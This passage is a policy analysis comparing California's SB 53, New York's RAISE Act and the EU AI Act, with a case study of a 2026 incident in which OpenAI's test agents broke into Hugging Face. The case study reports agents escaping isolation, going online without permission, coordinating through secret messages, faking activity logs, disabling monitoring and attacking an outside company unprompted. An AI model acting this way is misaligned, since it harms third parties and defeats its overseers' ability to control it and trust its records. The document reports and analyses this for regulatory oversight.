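The July draft had also covered models that "assist in a cyberattack". The final law covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid that criminals planned with a model but directed themselves might therefore fall outside the definition, even if it did billions of dollars of damage.

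The law then lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Incident | Condition for reporting | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | A theft that has not hurt anybody yet |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results | Harm that does not fit the definition of catastrophic risk |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | Damage to property or computer systems alone, unless another category covers it |
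| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Deception during a test designed to provoke it |

The July draft required companies to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights. Under the final law, companies have to report stolen weights only after someone is hurt, although a warning would be most useful before the thief uses the model.

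Only the deception category in SB 53 clearly covers near misses. A nuclear reporting rule limited to deaths and injuries would have excluded the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. If incident reporting is meant to warn of disasters before they happen, SB 53 leaves out much of the most useful evidence.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or the danger, so a company with poor monitoring may never have anything to report. The public can also file reports through the office's online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Starting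 in 2027, the office must produce an annual summary without company names, so the law's first year has passed without an official public count.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Because the state has no inspectors inside these companies, it relies heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

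The special whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but the legislature removed them. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report illegal conduct, but an engineer outside the safety team who noticed a danger that broke no law would have less protection.

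A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents and publish basic transparency reports.

A $1 million penalty is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A fine of 4% of revenue, as under the GDPR, would be $20 million for the same company. The law does not define what counts as a single violation, so a court might count several failures separately and impose a larger total. SB 53 also leaves other legal claims in place. If a model hurt people after its developer had ignored its own published framework, the victims' lawyers would probably use the framework as evidence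 of carelessness, and the damages could be far larger than the penalty.

### "Trust but verify"

The main argument for such a limited law is that officials don't yet know enough to write a stricter one. The July committee analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". Policymakers call this the evidence dilemma.

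*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published in November, explains SB 53's approach. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. The government can then check the companies' claims and use what it learns to write better policy. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way of collecting the information that a stricter law would need.

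SB 53 is weaker on verification than on disclosure. It gives the state documents to read and lets it seek a penalty, but it provides no auditors, inspectors or right to test a model. Ziosi and colleagues' report calls the law a "critical first step" and says California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Two of them are close to the policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 expert group and has since joined Anthropic, and the other now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

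### Objections from both sides

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Critics of AI safety laws argued that the evidence of danger was too thin to justify regulation and that early safeguards could hold back innovation. These objections were serious for SB 1047, which might have kept a model off the market, but they are much weaker for SB 53, which can delay a release only until the developer finishes the paperwork. The leading developers were also publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law passed, and one of them, Anthropic, supported the bill.

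If the companies were already doing most of this, however, the law may have changed little for them beyond making voluntary promises enforceable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), describes SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to reach goals similar to SB 1047's through transparency instead of direct mandates. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable, but under SB 53 a company can accurately disclose a serious danger and still release the model if its framework permits that.

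Tyler Johnston, founder of the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." By August 2026, even OpenAI was saying the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project has publicly accused OpenAI several times of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

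OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and had clarified the wording in the safety report it released with the model.

That answer may be sincere, but OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and judged whether the model met it, which is a problem with letting companies write their own rules. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no provision on whether they should treat a safety framework the same way. The law has an exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but none for a company that breaks its own framework.

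The second round of accusations, in September, depended less on interpretation. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. The framework committed the company to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a risk tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety documents for these models did not mention the tiers.

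OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model, so OpenAI would still have to explain why it left the tiers out. The September allegation therefore looks stronger than the February one. If a court accepted it and treated each missing tier as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for three releases would be $12 million.

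In both complaints, public disclosure let the Midas Project, a small nonprofit, compare what OpenAI had promised with what it published, without a subpoena or a leaked document. But the nonprofit cannot sue for the penalty, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's actions against OpenAI have centered instead on the company's July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. When Bonta subpoenaed the company in September, his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, and the title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

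### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. New York's law, the RAISE Act, was narrowed in much the same way as California's. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53.

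| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
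| Start | Never took effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

New York's shorter deadline would give officials a better chance of responding while an incident is still unfolding. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. That department already examines banks and insurers, so its staff have more experience supervising companies than the staff of California's emergency-services office.

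## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

Like California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act requires frontier developers to assess their models' dangers and report serious incidents. It also lets the regulator test a model and have it taken off the market, which SB 53 does not do. Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026, more than five years after the European Commission proposed the law.

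### A chapter the first draft lacked

The Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It imposed few or no duties on most other uses. The draft had no rules for companies that built models with many uses, such as writing poems, screening applicants and debugging software.

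Some governments had noticed this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its version of the bill a week after the release, but left most details on general-purpose AI for later. The European Parliament wrote fuller duties into its version in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. In December negotiators settled on a chapter with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

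The Act's history is mixed evidence on whether broad statutes can keep up with AI. The 2021 draft did not address general-purpose models, the development that soon mattered most, but legislators corrected the omission about a year after ChatGPT appeared. They could do so because the bill was still under negotiation. If they had passed the draft quickly, they would have needed a second law to cover these models.

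### Duties for every provider

A "provider" is broadly a company that develops a model and offers it in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* lists four main duties. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give regulators this documentation on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

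Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough test of whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This partly settles when a changed model counts as a new one, which any AI licensing system would have to decide. But computing is an imperfect measure, since a little retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

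### Systemic-risk models

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it is much broader than California's.

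Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and there is no revenue test, so a startup with no sales can be covered. A provider can try to show that its model is less dangerous than the presumption implies. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, considering factors such as their number of users and access to tools.

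The threshold is already becoming outdated. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Unlike California's officials, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, although Parliament or the Council can block the change. As of July 2026, the Commission had left it at 10^25.

*Article 55* sets out four extra duties for these providers:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
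- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure

Nearly all of these duties are standards rather than rules. Article 55 does not specify how many days a company has to report an incident, or what kind of thief its security must stop.

### What the Code of Practice adds

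The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail on these duties. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable levels of capability at which a model becomes more dangerous, and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office, normally by release. It must usually bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one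 already found safe or that it could not find anyone qualified.

The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. Companies have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike California's rule, the five-day deadline covers stolen model weights even if nobody has been hurt, so the Code is much more likely to give officials a usable warning.

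Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties behind it either way. A company that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission also says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests for information. If the Commission fines a company, it must take the company's commitments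 under the Code into account.

Signing the Code does not give a company immunity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies. Breaking the Code is not a separate offense, so the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, whereas California can seek a penalty just because a developer broke its own published framework. The Code is much more detailed than SB 53 about what companies' frameworks should contain, but the companies still choose their own risk levels and run most of the tests.

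### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because these talks would continue. But the Commission can now use formal powers if talks fail.

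If a developer reports that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and the Office doubts the tests behind that claim, the Office can demand the developer's documentation under *Article 91*, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

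If the documents are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without suspecting a violation, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. American investigations, by contrast, usually start with a possible breach of the law.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's source code, its weights and the systems that host it, with at least as much access as the company's own employees have. Access to the weights would let evaluators study the model's internal workings. Officials may also make the company turn off logging that would record what they do. This matters because logs could reveal the test questions, and the developer could then train its next model to pass them.

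Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This resembles an American consent order, so even a comprehensive statute may develop partly through settlements.

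In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market. It needs only an initial finding that the company broke the Act. The emergency power would therefore not apply if a developer had followed every rule and its model was still dangerous. The Commission would have to rely on its general power to restrict a model "where necessary and appropriate", which gives it more discretion but also gives the developer more to dispute in court.

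A recall also works much better for a model that a company runs on its own servers than for one that people have downloaded. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights that developers ranked above leading American models in a blind coding comparison. The Commission could order its developer to stop offering it in Europe, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

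### Fines and the staff behind them

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The same limit applies to a company that withholds information, misleads the Office or refuses access to a model, so hiding evidence does not automatically lead to a lower fine than admitting a violation. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

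The Commission can fine a company for poor precautions before anyone is harmed. This avoids part of the judgment-proof problem, since the company's incentive to take precautions no longer depends on whether it could pay for a catastrophe. The incentive does depend on whether officials notice violations. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion could save €20 million a year by skipping a required safeguard. The maximum fine is €300 million. If the Office has a 10% chance each year of catching the violation and imposing the full fine, the expected penalty is €30 million a year, so complying is cheaper. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is €15 million, which is less than the company saves by skipping the safeguard.

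That makes staffing important. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a study by the nonprofit Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Office also promotes AI innovation alongside its regulatory work. The US Congress ended a similar combination of roles in nuclear power when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

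A few dozen specialists can follow five or ten frontier developers reasonably closely, which they could never do for the millions of organizations under the GDPR. But each developer has far more people who understand its models than the Office does. The Digital Omnibus has also added to the Office's work by making it supervise AI products built by the same corporate group as the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For those products, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Most frontier developers do their main research outside the EU, so an inspection in Dublin or Paris might not reveal much about how they train a model.

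### Five years of starting dates

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine their providers |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, postponed from August 2026 |
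| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

For the first year, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties, but the Commission could not fine them for noncompliance. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, describes that year as one of support and informal talks. Older models have a longer deadline, which matters more for open models that people keep using for years than for the models of leading developers, who replace theirs every few months.

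The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of technical standards, but the final text sets fixed dates. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council adopted it on June 29, 2026, and it took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Until then, companies had to keep preparing for the original deadline.

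Parliament and the Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and late national regulators. Citing a European Parliament briefing, Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The dates for the general-purpose chapter did not change. That chapter needed one central regulator instead of 27 national ones, and the Code gave companies something to follow before formal standards existed.

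Even so, the duties became enforceable three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. California's much narrower SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. The EU moved faster when it used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban applies from December 2, 2026, about 11 months after the scandal over Grok. California's attorney general had used existing law to order xAI to stop within weeks of the scandal.

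### Access, cost and early results

The strongest argument for the chapter is the information it gives officials. American agencies can subpoena documents when they investigate a possible violation, and developers have voluntarily let government scientists test some models, but no US authority has a general right to inspect a frontier model. The Next Web reports that in the months before August, when the AI Office did not yet have that right, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A voluntary system lets a company refuse access when its model is most worrying. A legal right will help only if the Office uses it and has people who can run the tests.

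Critics' complaints about cost are well supported, at least for the high-risk rules. In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council acknowledged that the compliance burden had been "heavier than expected". In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before key duties began. The Commission refused to delay the general-purpose duties, and Mistral signed the Code soon afterward. The evidence of cost is weaker for the general-purpose duties. A company that can pay for 10^25 operations can usually afford a safety team, and most leading developers already tested for several of the Code's dangers. The documentation and copyright duties may be harder on smaller firms.

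The complaint about vague duties is also partly right. "Adequate" cybersecurity could mean protection against a careless employee or against a foreign intelligence service. The Code narrows the range for companies that sign it, but a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to guess what else the Commission will accept. But more precise rules in 2024 would probably have been out of date by 2026, and the experts who wrote the Code can revise it more easily than legislators can amend the Act.

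How far the Act applies to models still in internal testing is disputed. Critics who want stronger enforcement also worry that officials depend on what developers choose to report. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three nonprofits and their supporters argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

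The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how quickly it might act. That law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025. The case took two years even though central enforcement avoided the GDPR's disputes over which country's regulator was in charge.

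Fining American companies also creates political risk for the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate, according to Soares. Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises are American, so the office may face similar threats whenever it proposes a large fine or a recall.

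## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: one incident under both approaches

Three weeks before the AI Office's powers took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision.) The AI Office responded under the AI Act, while California's attorney general used general laws that long predate AI. The break-in caused modest damage and no known injuries, but hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to. This is the kind of near miss that advance rules are supposed to catch.

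### From the first warnings to the disclosure

Developers use Hugging Face to share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began at OpenAI in May, two months before the break-in, when agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving messages for each other during training. Late that month, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant these events were, and OpenAI resumed its tests after making repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

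The July test measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck left the test environment and searched for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, whose systems they entered around July 11. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

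Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. The California Attorney General's Office, however, says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The discrepancy bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all.

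The agents accessed five customer datasets on Hugging Face. Within a week of the disclosure, OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model that drove most of the attack (OpenAI, 2026). It also delayed some training runs. OpenAI made these changes before any authority ordered it to, but about two months after the first warnings.

OpenAI let outside investigators in, but only for a narrow purpose. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at the company. METR took no payment and concentrated on how the models behaved between July 7 and July 13 (METR, 2026). The investigators did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned fixes. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards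 had worked. Their work is good evidence about the agents, but a court would also want to know what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June, and the public has mainly the company's own account of that.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

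The result follows mostly from the wording of the definition of a critical safety incident, which a California State Assembly bill analysis reproduces. A loss of control counts only if it is "causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but they had injured nobody. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The agents' conduct fits the description of such a risk quite well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

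The deception category is harder to rule out. It applies, even if nobody is hurt, when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The category has an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

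That reading is too generous to OpenAI. The exception covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. According to Mission Local's account of the outside investigation, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and the first messages appeared in ordinary training, before the July test began. OpenAI could still argue that models trying to cheat on a test did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but that argument is awkward because the company called the incident a "warning shot" about agents taking dangerous actions that no human directed. The deception category arguably required a report, so the state's answer was less obvious than Snow suggested.

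A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit makes sense, because an ordinary theft of customer passwords has little to do with catastrophic risk. But it is a weaker reason to exclude this incident, in which the models themselves carried out the attack.

The developer is also the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, but these are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had warned the state about its research models.

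### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement, but a report on the July attack would have added little.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of discovering it. One kind of incident was a covered model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The break-in clearly fits that description, and the bill did not require that anyone be injured. But the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, critical harms meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in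 damage, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits unsupervised.

The break-in probably increased risk, because for several days hundreds of agents held stolen credentials to a platform that developers around the world rely on, and nobody at OpenAI was watching them. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it only revealed an existing risk. The model was probably large enough to be covered, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to its released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

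If OpenAI discovered its role on July 20, its report would have been due on July 23, two days after it disclosed that role publicly. If the unauthorized internet use in late May had counted as an incident, the attorney general would have known about it some six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But a few agents going online without permission much less clearly meets the requirement of "demonstrably" raising the risk of mass casualties than the break-in did. SB 1047 was therefore more likely to require a report once the news was public than when officials could still have used it to prevent the attack.

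Among the bill's other provisions, yearly outside audits might have helped more, because they might have found the weak monitoring. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks the bill would have let the state begin setting up such audits and require companies to take additional precautions. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would not have applied to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The required shutdown ability would have been of little use while the company did not know anything was wrong.

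In 2024, eight of California's representatives in Congress urged the governor to veto SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the incident. The break-in showed that agents can escape human control, a risk once dismissed as science fiction, but it doesn't show that SB 1047 would have stopped them.

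### The AI Office's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Accounts of when it sent the first requests range from August 24 to September 1. The earlier date is more reliable because it comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the Office.

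Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She did not name the companies. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55.

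These questions address the causes of the break-in more directly than anything California's emergency office could ask for under SB 53. The AI Office could also ask them of companies that had reported no incident. This is a considerable advantage of a comprehensive statute, because developers whose agents have not yet escaped may have the same weaknesses.

#### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

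The Office may still lack authority over the test itself. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it is "placed on the market or put into service". Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude this exemption covers OpenAI's test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

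The Commission could reply in at least three ways. First, it could argue that Article 55's duty to reduce systemic risks extends to a model's development, and that this would mean little if the Act did not apply to anything that happened at that stage. OpenAI could answer that the duty applies only to models a company eventually offers in Europe, and that it never intentionally let this one out of the laboratory.

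The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions and the agents reached real servers. But the Act's provisions on real-world testing are written for trials that a company plans, such as testing a system on volunteers, so they fit an escape poorly.

The Commission's most promising reply concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released around the time of the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that agents running on this model repeated one of the attacks and copied private data from Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe at the time, it could hardly call the model unreleased. But the unreleased model did most of the damage, and a case limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would not settle the more important question of whether the rules cover unreleased models.

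If the exemption protects internal testing, the Act will have a serious gap, because companies remove safeguards in some tests and their internal models are often more capable than anything they sell. But lawmakers included the exemption because they reasonably did not want researchers to have to set up a compliance process before running an experiment, and most experiments cannot hurt anyone outside the company.

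The Article 55 duties already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2. OpenAI might argue that a fine for the break-in would punish it retroactively. The Commission could avoid that argument by basing its case on how OpenAI has contained its models since August. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, OpenAI's report on it was due by July 25.

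### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community or many people.

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. He says OpenAI knew that its models could hack and sometimes behaved deceptively, but removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says the company was assuring the public at the time that it conducted such tests under strict control. This second claim resembles the Federal Trade Commission's deception cases and does not require that anyone was injured. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the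 company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That is a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but a weak defense against the charge that OpenAI's assurances were false.

The investigation has already led OpenAI to admit to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The incidents presumably vary a great deal in seriousness, but voluntary disclosure had left out about two-thirds of them. Bonta says OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it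 knew about.

Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites the company's October report that agents working inside it had disabled monitoring, and a later research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. This is legitimate, but other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. A mandatory reporting law reduces this problem because a company cannot then protect itself by staying silent.

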